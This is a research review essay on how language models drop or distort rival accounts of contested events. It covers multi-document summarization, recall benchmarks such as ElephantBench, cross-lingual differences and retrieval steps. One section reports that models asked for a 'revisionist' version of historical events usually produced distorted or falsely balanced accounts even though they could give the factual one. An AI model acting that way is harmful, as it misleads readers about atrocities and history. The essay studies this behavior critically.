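The plain request, the one ordinary users are most likely to type, did much worse than the others because it often led to false consensus.

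The evidence is limited, though. It covers one event and two national traditions, and the paper doesn't report how many summaries the judge scored or which model wrote them. If there was only one summary per prompt, a single odd output could have produced the 0.47. No human rated the summaries either. The differences among the top three prompts are too small to be meaningful given these limits. The gap between them and the plain request is more believable, since three quite different instructions all did better.

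The perfect scores are also partly circular. The adversarial prompt told the model to keep the disagreement and attribute each claim, and the judge gave points for doing both. The paper even defines neutrality as representing the conflict and attributing claims without endorsing either side. A score of 1.00 therefore shows that the model followed its instructions. The academic prompt is more informative because, as quoted in the paper, it doesn't mention disagreement. The model still preserved the conflict when asked to write like a historian, so it could apparently report both versions without being told to.

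A model can follow an instruction to report disagreement and still leave out some of the accounts. For example, the one-sentence summary "Romanian sources call the attack a victory, while Turkish sources call it a failed assassination" is neutral, attributes both claims and preserves the conflict, so it might well get full marks. But it omits the casualty figures, the impalements that the Turkish article emphasizes, and any third version of the night. The researchers could not detect such losses because they did not list the accounts in both articles and count how many survived in the summary.

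Some accounts could also disappear before the model starts writing. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which asks models to compare two narratives, treats two sentences as conflicting if they concern the same fact and can't both be true. It treats a sentence as unique if nothing in the other narrative refers to that fact. A step that looks only for conflicts would miss unique claims, which matter a great deal in history because one side often says nothing about what the other remembers. For most of two decades, for example, the Russian articles had hardly anything that the Romanian claim about the deportations from Bessarabia could contradict. Creanga and colleagues didn't run their summary experiment on Bessarabia, so it is unknown whether the deportations would have survived in the summaries.

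Prompts that ask for balance can have side effects too. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) tells a model to attribute information and acknowledge conflicting viewpoints, but to avoid definitive claims unless multiple documents clearly support them. A model that followed this prompt could state the dominant account as fact and hedge an account that appears in only one document, even if that document is a good source.

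### Ten articles on one news story

The DiverseSumm test, introduced in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023), includes a list of different answers prepared before anyone looks at a summary, which the Târgoviște experiment lacks. It covers 245 news stories, with ten articles each. For every story, GPT-3.5 wrote questions that the articles answer differently, such as what insulin prices mean for the wider healthcare system. GPT-3.5 then extracted each article's answers, a smaller model grouped similar ones, and human annotators checked the results. A group of answers roughly corresponds to an account, although many of the answers complement one another instead of conflicting.

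Human raters found that 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles, but the summaries covered only 37% of the answers. GPT-3.5 did about as well, with 98% faithfulness and 36% coverage. The researchers had already adjusted the prompts by hand to maximize coverage.

Answers found in more of the articles were also more likely to appear in the summaries, which is unequal omission with support measured by the number of documents. However, the finding depends on GPT-4's judgments, and in the closest check its coverage scores correlated at only 0.36 with human ratings. Common answers may also have been more relevant to the story than rare ones, and the experiment didn't control for relevance.

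All of these models are now obsolete. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report the newest results on DiverseSumm, for five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They prompted the models for perspectives found in only some of the articles. If sources disagreed about an important fact, the models were to present both versions with attribution "rather than silently adopting the most widely repeated one".

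For comparison, the researchers paid people to write new summaries of 24 of the stories, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters who didn't know who wrote each summary scored the human ones 0.44 points higher on average for informativeness and 0.38 higher for faithfulness. The models scored 0.08 higher for coherence. So people with enough time still did better with conflicting news reports, at least compared with the models of that spring. But informativeness ratings don't measure how many accounts a summary includes, so we can't use these results to work out how far coverage has risen from 37%.

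### Choosing what to include before writing

A model given ten articles and one prompt has to choose the content and write the text at the same time. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these tasks. A model first breaks each article into key points, a statistical method selects a varied set of them, and the model then writes a summary from that set.

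The selection method is a determinantal point process, which favors sets whose members differ from one another. It starts with a table *L* of the similarity between every pair of key points. The probability of choosing a set *S* is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers *S*:

P(*S*) ∝ det(*L*ₛ)

If two key points have similarity *s* to each other and each has similarity 1 to itself, the determinant is 1 − *s*². This is 0.19 for near copies with *s* = 0.9 and 0.96 for points that have little in common, with *s* = 0.2, so the method is about five times as likely to choose the second pair. Six newspapers that reprint one police bulletin would therefore gain little from the repetition.

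The next table shows the share of DiverseSumm questions that the summaries answered correctly, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | One prompt | All key points, no selection | Selected key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 57% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 35% | 37% |

Selection helped every model without making the summaries longer. The improvement was 11 to 14 percentage points for three of the models but only 3 for GPT-4o, which had the best score with a single prompt. Stronger models may gain less from this method, although four models are too few to establish that. Even the best combination left about four in ten questions without a correct answer.

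The method could leave out one version of a disputed fact, because it is designed to find differences in content rather than disagreement. "The shooting killed 379 people" and "The shooting killed 1,500 people" are nearly identical sentences, so a similarity score may mark one as redundant. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't test this, but anyone applying the method to death tolls would need to.

Some selection methods remove rival accounts on purpose. *Narrative Consolidation* (Finger, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) combined the four Gospels' accounts of Holy Week into one chronological story, a project that goes back to Tatian's *Diatessaron* in the second century. Its programs went through a list of 169 events in order and chose one Gospel's version of each. The most successful rule, taking the longest version, scored 0.947 out of 1 for overlap with a human-made combined text, compared with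 0.813 for choosing at random.

That rule works because the human-made text merges details from all four Gospels, so the longest version usually shares the most with it. The researchers chose the Gospels because they regard the accounts as complementary and found no significant contradictions in the chronology they adopted. They warn that the rule may fail where sources conflict. It would be a particularly bad rule for accounts of a massacre, because an official inquiry is likely to be much longer than a villager's testimony. The experiment shows that a text can score well as a unified story even though it keeps only one version of each event.

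### A separate speaker for each document

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and gave each document its own "speaker" model. The system imitates a panel discussion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth it. One model plans the topics. A moderator then picks the relevant documents for each topic and writes a question suited to each document. The document's speaker finds the three most relevant passages and lists the points they offer for yes and for no. The points go into an outline, labeled by document and by side, and a final step turns the outline into a summary.

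The researchers compared MoDS with eight other methods, all using the same version of GPT-4. Every method had the instruction to use as many documents as possible and to write three sentences per topic. Sets had about ten documents, with roughly 62% to 65% on the larger side. For the debate questions, the summaries cited this share of the documents:

| Method | Three topics | Five topics |
|---|---|---|
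| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 67% |
| Each document summarized first, then combined | 79% | 86% |
| MoDS | 87% | 91% |

The single prompt did even worse on a second collection, of controversial web searches, with 52% and 58%. Putting excerpts from all the documents in one prompt, instead of consulting the speakers separately, also made the MoDS outline worse. The share of documents it covered under each debate topic fell from 78% to 46%, and the number of points fell by more than half. Much of the improvement therefore came from the separate readings.

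A summary can cite a document for a minor detail and omit its main argument, so a citation doesn't prove that a viewpoint survived. Human ratings give some support for the citation results. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the balance of the debate summaries at 4.03 for MoDS and 3.55 for the single prompt. The difference was larger for individual paragraphs, which scored 3.84 and 2.78. A summary can therefore look fairly balanced as a whole while individual paragraphs lean to one side, which could mislead someone who reads only the paragraph on who was to blame.

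Balepur and colleagues designed the system for questions on which both answers are equally valid, and they explicitly exclude questions such as whether the earth is flat. The system could produce false balance if its documents included a discredited historical account.

### When the speakers talk to one another

In MoDS, the speakers report to a moderator and never argue among themselves. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models discuss a question with each other and found that discussion made them lose facts. The researchers broke 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit into short factual statements. They marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understands the issue. Each model agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, and the group then discussed the question for three rounds.

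Before the discussion, the agents together stated essentially all of the critical facts. With every agent able to read every other agent's replies, the share that still appeared anywhere in the group's final replies on the news stories was:

- 32% for GPT-4.1
- 65% for Gemini 3
- 72% for Qwen 3.5

Repetition alone doesn't explain the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds without contact, they lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when they talked. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones. This would be a serious problem for a contested event, where the dispute may be over a number, a date or who gave an order.

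The paper also reports how well each agent kept the facts it was assigned. These figures are much lower than the group figures above, but they exaggerate the loss because they divide the number of facts an agent kept by the number it started with or ended up stating. An agent that kept its four facts and learned four more from the others would score 4/8, or 50%, despite having lost nothing. The group figures don't have this problem.

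The agents' positions converged as facts disappeared. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the setup, the final majority agreed with the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so part of the consensus probably reflected the model's existing leanings. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts. A summary of a contested event could therefore label two sides but include hardly any evidence for either. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents helped more, with 60% of critical facts surviving, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT versions. Gemini agents and Qwen agents had each preserved more on their own.

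The agents had to debate a question, not write a summary, so some facts may have dropped out because no agent needed to repeat them. Human checkers also agreed only moderately about which facts were critical (0.54 on the paper's agreement measure). Even so, the contrast with MoDS suggests keeping a written record of what each document contributed and writing the final summary from it, as MoDS does with its outline. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of evidence as a remedy for their agents, but they haven't tested one.

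### Default behavior or inability?

A model may drop an account because it treats "summarize" as a request for one settled story. If so, a better instruction should fix this. It may also drop an account because it can't keep track of everything in a large set of documents, in which case it will need a different procedure as well.

The Târgoviște experiment suggests that summaries lose conflicts between accounts because of how the model summarizes by default. The model had both versions of the event, and changing a sentence or two of the prompt raised conflict preservation from 0.60 to 1.00. Nearly all of the measured loss therefore seems to have come from the wording of the prompt, though the experiment covered only one event.

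With more documents, instructions are not enough to make a model use them all. The single-prompt version in the MoDS experiment was told to use as many documents as possible, but it still failed to cite between 33% and 48% of them. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit with newer models. They tested a subset of 120 documents or document sets from five collections, including DiverseSumm. Raters preferred the human summaries for informativeness 75% of the time when the models had a one-sentence prompt, and a detailed prompt lowered this only slightly, to 71%.

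But GPT-4 could find the arguments in the ignored documents when it read them one at a time, so its main weakness was in choosing from ten at once. In the three-topic debate summaries, the single prompt left 41% of documents uncited. Having the same model summarize each document first eliminated about half of that shortfall, and the MoDS procedure eliminated another fifth.

The remaining three-tenths of the shortfall may partly reflect a lack of space, since nine sentences can't cover ten documents well. With five topics instead of three, and so fifteen sentences instead of nine, the single prompt's coverage rose from 59% to 67%. The extra topics may have helped as well as the extra space, but some omissions probably result from the length the user requested rather than from what the model tends to include in a summary or how well it reads.

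These proportions apply to a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models probably lose less when they read many documents together. But length was still a problem in spring 2026. When Liu and colleagues had model judges compare summaries of scientific papers, human summaries beat model summaries on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points for the longest third. Official inquiries and collections of testimony can be far longer than a scientific paper.

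None of these studies varied both the instruction and the procedure on the same historical sources. The two Hunter reports and the Congress report on Amritsar would suit such an experiment. Historians could list the accounts in advance, and a model could then write summaries of equal length under four conditions, with either a plain request or an instruction to preserve disagreement, and with the documents supplied either all at once or one at a time. If the instruction alone recovered most of the missing accounts, the model's default idea of a summary would be the main cause of the omissions. The Târgoviște scores can't settle this, because an earlier step had already found the conflicts and given them to the model as a short list.

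## What models recall about disputed facts and events

The models that combined the Târgoviște articles or the ten news reports were given the conflicting accounts as input. A model answering closed-book, without source texts, may omit an account because it never learned it, but it may also omit one it did learn. Rewording the question can help only if the model learned the account.

Several recent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) help separate the two. Most ask for a single fact or a short text about an event, so they are better evidence of what a model could include in a summary written from memory than of what it would include.

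### Disagreements from rejected web pages

To find disputed facts, *DYNAMICQA* (2024) drew its questions from the edit histories of controversial Wikipedia articles. Its program searched for one-word substitutions that the next edit reversed, then filtered out vandalism and synonyms.

For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wanted facts that only a handful of web pages mention. Developers usually run web pages through a quality filter before training a model on them. Pan and colleagues ran one of these filters and kept the pages it rejected. They reasoned that models would have had little exposure to the facts on those pages, so gaps in memory would be easier to find.

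A language model labeled each page by subject. The researchers paired pages that shared a label or mentioned the same name, and the model decided whether the pages in each pair contradicted each other about a fact. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote two versions of a question for each of 4,127 contradictions, one that named the subject and one that only described it. For example, one version asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, and the other asks for the birth date of the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize.

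The 8,254 questions then went through three checks. A model checked that the original pages stated each answer, a web-searching program looked for independent support in authoritative sources, and three of the researchers, all computer scientists, reviewed what was left. The 1,094 questions that passed form a test called ElephantBench, named after the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. They come from just 402 separate disagreements, so the test covers less than the number of questions suggests.

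Pan and colleagues gave the questions to 32 models, which had no documents or search tools. The prompt told the models that if they recalled different values from different reputable sources, they should state all of them and note the disagreement. Few ordinary users would add this instruction, so everyday answers probably include both accounts less often than the answers in this test.

A model judge sorted the answers into three groups:

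- *Complete recall* means that the answer contains every verified account and nothing wrong.
- *Partial recall* means that it contains at least one account but not all of them, and nothing wrong.
- *Failed recall* means that it contains none of the accounts, or that it contains a wrong answer.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers they checked from four models.

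### Half the answers are incomplete

The best model, Kimi K3, recalled every account on 52.4% of the questions. On nearly all the others it recalled one account and left out another:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
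| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

An ordinary quiz with one accepted answer per question could miss this weakness, because the leading models would score about 97% if either account counted as correct. For the two Qwen models, size also helped less with completeness than with basic recall. The larger model's failure rate was 73 percentage points lower, but partial answers accounted for more than half of that improvement.

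The models differed in what they recalled. Taking the best of the 32 models' answers to each question raises complete recall to 81.2%. On each of the remaining 206 questions, no model recalled every account, but at least one recalled part of the answer.

One of the 206 failures concerns the 2007 death of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan. The country's Interior Ministry said that she had died of a gunshot wound to the neck, but officials also announced that she had fractured her skull against her car and that no bullet had killed her. The cause of death is disputed, and it affects who was responsible. Yet the question asks what officials "initially" announced, which invites a single answer. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the wording of the questions more than gaps in the models' knowledge.

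Few of the questions resemble the Bhutto case. Many ask for a date, a price, an age or a number of votes. News and public information is the largest category, at 39.4%. Another of the 206 questions asks how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. The two accepted answers are 78 and 80, and Pan and colleagues describe the case as a corrected tally, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake. A model that recalled only the right number would lose credit.

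Some of the disagreements aren't contradictions at all. A copy of the questions on the *Blind Men and the Elephant* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, accepts both 13 and 15 as the number of deaths in the Columbine High School shooting. The higher number includes the two gunmen, so both can be right. (This copy isn't the official release, and the questions in the published test may differ.)

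Averaged over all 32 models, complete recall was 38.9% for disagreements over measurements and estimates but 18.0% where sources reported different things. A dispute over who gave an order is more like the second type. If this pattern holds for historical disputes, the headline figure of 52.4% is too high for them.

### Is the missing account the rarer one?

Partial recall doesn't show which account a model left out. To find out whether rarity matters, Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each account in their web collection. Here the minority account is the one that appears in fewer documents, whatever historians think of it. They then estimated how recall changed as the number of documents on one side rose by a standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) and the other side stayed the same:

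| More documents for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commoner account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
| The rarer account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

Models are more likely to recall something about a disputed fact when more documents contain the more common account, but they usually give only that one account or the other. Partial answers tend to become complete when more documents contain the rarer account. This pattern would be expected if models omit accounts because those accounts were rare in the training data.

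However, the evidence is only a correlation. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used a public web collection as a stand-in for what the models had read. The correlation could also arise because, when a dispute has many documents on both sides, people often write about the dispute itself, and a single page explaining the disagreement can teach a model both accounts.

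The examples in the paper fit this explanation quite well. Thirty of the 32 models gave both accepted death tolls for the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and more than 100 million, usually as alternative historical estimates. Eighteen gave both dates for Mother Teresa's birth, typically explaining that one was actually the date of her baptism. None gave both 1975 and 1978 for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints, although 25 gave one of the two years. If explanations matter more than the number of documents, adding texts that discuss why accounts differ would help more than adding copies of a minority account to the training data. Researchers could test this by training small models on collections in which they control both the explanations and the number of documents.

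The estimates also don't show that models usually left out the rarer account, because they don't separate partial answers by which account they gave. Models did leave out the rarer account in at least one example. When asked the price of a cheap phone called the Freedom 251, 24 models gave a partial answer, and almost all of them gave the widely reported price of about $4 and left out the $7 report.

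### Does reasoning bring out the other account?

Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering raised complete recall in ElephantBench by 14.0 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 31% to 45%, and by 12.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning gives a model no new sources, so these models must already have had many of the missing accounts in memory but left them out of their closed-book answers.

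Another benchmark from 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. No model reliably acknowledged that the claims were disputed, and reasoning mode hurt more than it helped.

The choice of models could explain much of this. Large gains from reasoning are exceptions in ElephantBench. Reasoning raised complete recall by 0.7 to 4.4 points for most sizes of Qwen3.5 and lowered it slightly for the two smallest. Across 22 comparisons with and without reasoning, the average gain was 4.1 points for disagreements about dates and the boundaries of events. For every other type of disagreement it was less than 2 points, too little to rule out chance. Four models chosen from such a group could easily do worse with reasoning overall.

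The tasks also differ. ElephantBench prompts a model to look for a second value, and reasoning gives the model time to search its memory for one. Without that instruction, a model may use the time to settle on the best answer and report only that. Pan and colleagues saw something similar even with the instruction when they asked Qwen3.5-4B for the date of Marilyn Monroe's death. Without reasoning, the model answered August 5, 1962, and added that some accounts gave August 4. With reasoning, it gave only August 5 and stated that no reputable source reported a different date.

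The difference in scoring is a less convincing explanation. Fane and Surdeanu looked for an acknowledgment of the dispute, while ElephantBench requires the rival answer. When Qwen3.5-2B used reasoning on a question about Frederick Douglass's birth year, it gave 1818 and mentioned "occasional variations" without naming 1817. It lost credit in ElephantBench, but a test of acknowledgment might well have accepted the answer. This difference would make reasoning look better on the Wikidata claims, but Fane and Surdeanu found the opposite.

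The most likely explanation is that both the models and the instructions differed. Running both sets of questions on the same models, with and without the request for every value, would show whether this is right. For historical summaries, turning on reasoning doesn't replace asking for rival accounts.

### Who invented the radio depends on the language

If a model names someone when asked in one language but leaves that person out in another, it has evidently learned the name. Asking the same question in different languages is therefore a useful test of whether a model lacks an account or only omits it from its answer.

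Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. They used twelve languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. The next table shows how often the answers named a claimant:

| Claimant | Invention | In the claimant's associated language | In other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
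| Bi Sheng | Movable type | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | 99% (English) | 98% |

The Wright brothers appear in nearly every answer in every language, but Santos-Dumont, whom Brazil celebrates as the inventor of the airplane, appears less often in languages other than Portuguese. People who ask in English are therefore less likely to learn about the rival claim, and they can't tell from the answer that it would have been different in another language.

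The researchers also measured erasure, which they define as an answer naming one inventor as settled fact and mentioning no rival. The rate was 11.2% for open questions, which are closer to what most people would ask, and 3.1% for questions that already named two claimants, such as "Who invented X, A or B?" The overall rate of 4.6% is misleading because about four-fifths of the answers were to the second kind of question. For insulin, where models tend to name the Canadian Frederick Banting and leave out the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, the rate was 23.6% across both kinds.

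The erasure rate also misses some omissions. It was just 0.8% for radio, yet Popov was absent from about half of the answers in languages other than Russian. An answer avoids erasure if it mentions any rival, so a third or fourth claimant can disappear without affecting the score. The same problem would arise with a contested event that has more than two accounts, so an evaluator has to check each account separately.

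It is unclear why the language matters so much. One reason may be that more people have written about Popov in Russian. The effect hardly changed when Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, but Wikipedia is a small part of the models' training data, so this explanation could still be right. The models also answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the effect could come from the language of the question or of the answer. Asking in one language and requesting an answer in another would separate these possibilities. Two models coded the answers without a human check, though they agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who was named.

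In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) studied more sensitive disputes than who deserves credit for an invention. With a historian's advice, they wrote 14 statements about Romania's past and put them to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and then write an essay.

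Answers in all four languages nearly always agreed that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. They differed more on questions tied to national identity. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the consensus across models and languages, answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on whether most of Transylvania's population was Romanian in 1918. Answers in Russian scored 0.31 on whether the people, language and culture of Roman Dacia continued after the Romans left. This continuity is central to the Romanian account of the nation's origins.

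Chance explains some of these differences. When the researchers repeated a yes-or-no question four times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. The researchers also told the models not to answer "It depends", so the yes-or-no results can't show whether the models would have mentioned the other account. The models had more room to do so in the essays, but the judge was told to rate only how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. Even so, anyone who audits summaries of a contested event should ask for them in the languages of all the groups involved.

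### Telling an event through an invented witness

Some users ask for one person's view of an event instead of a neutral account. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) studied what happens when a model plays that person. The researchers collected 197 events from 2000 to early 2025. Each event had a directly affected speaker, who was present, suffered harm or controlled what happened, and an indirectly affected speaker who was further away, such as an analyst or an advocate. GPT-4o suggested the speakers, the researchers revised them, and the model then described each event in both roles.

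The researchers tested whether the model turned these speakers into caricatures. They had the model describe each event without a speaker and introduce each speaker without an event. They used the typical words in these two sets of texts to build a scale from language about the event to language about the speaker's identity. A higher "exaggeration" score means an answer is closer to the identity end. Directly affected speakers averaged 0.458 and indirectly affected ones 0.384, a moderate difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The two speakers also often contradicted each other, especially about military, political and moral questions.

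Calling this exaggeration assumes that real people would talk less about their own situation, and the study has no real testimony to compare with. A survivor describing an attack would naturally say more about being a survivor than a policy analyst would. The paired speakers can also differ in opinion, not just in distance from the event. For the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end federal protection for abortion rights, the direct speaker is a woman seeking an abortion and the indirect one is a pro-life advocate. A contradiction between their accounts doesn't show how being directly affected changes a story.

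Nobody can trace an invented witness's words to a source, which is the larger problem for history. Saidiya Hartman made clear when she was imagining, but a model that speaks as "a survivor" in a summary could make readers think that a missing testimony exists.

A safer design gives the model a text to retell. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) has models rewrite reports of real events as one of twelve narrators, including a victim, a perpetrator, a historian and a bereaved family. An evaluator can then compare each story with its source. The same models also wrote ordinary summaries. The stories average 194 words and the summaries 304, so any comparison of what they leave out has to allow for the difference in length.

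### When users ask for the false version

A request can also steer a model toward an account that the evidence contradicts. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested this with HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. (The project's page from January 2025 is titled *Defending against LLM Propaganda*, but the figures here come from the latest version of the paper.) Each event has a "factual" version, based on mainstream scholarship, and a "revisionist" one, which they define as a documented distortion promoted by a government or an ideological movement. This definition excludes ordinary reinterpretations of the evidence, which historians also call *revisionist*.

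Gemma 3, a Google model, turned every event into requests for 11 kinds of text, such as a plain answer, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a speech and a social media post. In one set, the requests were neutral. In the other, they pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations. Three model judges then decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual version. These are the shares that weren't:

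| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

All five models are old and small or medium-sized, so current ones could behave quite differently. But the increase is too large to come from a lack of knowledge. Qwen3-32B gave an acceptable answer to 86% of the neutral requests, so it could usually produce the factual version but gave a different one when asked to. A user who wants a summary of a massacre "from a patriotic perspective" might get one without any warning about what it leaves out.

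When asked neutrally, the models rarely stated the revisionist version as fact, which accounted for at most 4.2% of any model's failed answers. Between 72% and 86% of the failures were either distortion, which softens the event, for example with euphemisms, or false balance, which treats the two versions as equally valid. A reader would find these harder to notice than an outright lie.

Social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debate arguments failed most often, while textbook chapters, fact checks and structured data records failed least. Length probably matters, since museum labels had only about 80 words and textbook chapters had at least 700. But it can't be the only reason, because the speeches had 350 words or more. Speeches are supposed to honor or persuade, which may encourage a model to leave out unpleasant facts.

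#### How much of the neutral failure rate is real?

Several features of the test make the neutral failure rates hard to interpret. In the debate request, the user asked for balanced arguments for and against a claim, but the judges were supposed to fail any answer that didn't support the factual side, so a model could fail for doing exactly what the user asked.

Vague requests caused other failures. One was for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded, but the model invented a dam collapse. This error doesn't repeat the Soviet cover story, so it is hard to call it revisionism.

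Some of the neutral requests may also have the opposite problem of containing part of the answer, because Gemma was given the factual version when it wrote them. If so, the results are a less pure test of memory than ElephantBench.

The measured failure rate also depended on the judge. For GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers, it was 8.3% with one judge and 28.2% with another. The judges' majority vote agreed with most of the human raters on 86% of a sample of 30 answers. The raters were five graduate students in language technology, and no historian rated answers or helped choose the reference versions.

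Differences between countries need even more caution. Iran had the highest failure rate, 53%, but only one event. Comparing Guinea, at 38% over 50 events, with Germany, at 11% over 75, is more informative. Ortu and colleagues suggest that limited documentation in English may leave models with fewer good sources, which would fit the correlation between documents and recall in ElephantBench. Errors in the dataset may also contribute. One Guinea entry dates the country's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 in its title and 1968 in its factual version.

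### The same answer can pass one test and fail another

ElephantBench rewards a model for giving both accounts, and HistoricalMisinfo penalizes it for treating both as equally valid. The conflict is easiest to see with a false claim. The Hugging Face copy of *Blind Men and the Elephant* includes a question about the city of Barack Obama's birth, with both Honolulu and Mombasa as accepted answers. Obama was born in Honolulu, and the Kenyan birthplace is a conspiracy theory. The next table applies the rules of both tests to three possible answers, although the question isn't part of HistoricalMisinfo:

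| Answer | ElephantBench's rules | HistoricalMisinfo's rules |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in Honolulu. | Partial recall | Pass |
| Some reports say Honolulu and others say Mombasa. | Complete recall | Fail, for false balance |
| He was born in Honolulu, and the claim that he was born in Mombasa is false. | Probably complete recall | Pass |

The first answer is correct and sufficient, but ElephantBench would mark it as incomplete. The second is the worst of the three but would get full marks on ElephantBench. The third would probably do well on both tests, because ElephantBench's judge looks for the rival answer and doesn't require the model to endorse it. A model can therefore satisfy both tests by mentioning the rival account and telling readers how well supported it is, though neither test requires it to do both.

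Tests designed for questions of opinion can reward inaccurate answers when applied to facts. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the viewpoints on a question appear in a model's answers, using 60 questions, eight models and ratings from 1,208 people in the United States. A model always scores higher for covering more viewpoints. That is reasonable for a question of values, but on a historical event a model would score higher for including a denialist account.

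HistoricalMisinfo avoids this problem but works less well for disputes that are still open, because it has only one factual version of each event. The same Hugging Face copy lists "accidental" and "murdered" as accepted descriptions of the death of Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed in Gaza in 2003. A test with a single factual version would have to treat one of these as true and the other as a distortion.

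The rule on death tolls has a similar effect. The HistoricalMisinfo judges accept numbers higher than the reference and penalize only those that understate the scale. This guards against denial, but it could also pass an exaggerated toll or fail a legitimate lower estimate. If the reference for Peru's internal war gave the truth commission's 69,280 deaths, an answer with Rendon's total of about 48,000 might count as minimizing the violence.

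A test of historical summaries would therefore need different rules for accounts with different levels of support. A summary of Amritsar should fail if it gives the official 379 deaths without the higher estimates, but it should not fail for omitting the abandoned count of 294.

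## Answers that models build from search results and archives

A model can report an account it never learned if a search finds a document containing it. Search could therefore fill some of the gaps in closed-book answers, but it also adds steps where an account can be lost, and readers can't see most of those steps.

### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose someone asks how many people died at Amritsar in 1919. The system first turns the question into search terms. "Amritsar riot" and "Jallianwala Bagh massacre" refer to the same event but will probably bring up different documents, so a one-sided noun in the question can affect every later step.

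The system then looks for matching pages in an index. The index doesn't include material that nobody has put online, and some site owners block the system from their pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (December 2025), Grossman, Liu and colleagues collected thousands of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it never cited 21 popular publishers, all of which had blocked the crawler that Google uses for this purpose. They include the BBC, Reuters and the academic publishers Wiley and Nature. If a historian had corrected a death toll only in a journal on Wiley's site, Gemini could not have cited the article there.

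Next, the system ranks the pages and passes the first few to the model. Even a cut that favors nobody is harder on a rare account. If *m* out of ten pages contain an account and the system picks five pages at random, the chance that the account reaches the model is:

P(account reaches the model) = 1 − C(10 − *m*, 5) / C(10, 5)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* pages from *a*. An account that appears on one page has a 50% chance of being included, an account on two pages has a 78% chance, and an account on six or more is certain to be included. Real systems don't pick pages at random. Ranking by popularity would probably increase the difference between common and rare accounts, while ranking for variety could reduce it.

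The model then writes an answer from the pages it received and may ignore some of them. Finally, the system adds citations. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, show three sources and put the rest behind a button, so a reader may see a judgment without seeing who made it.

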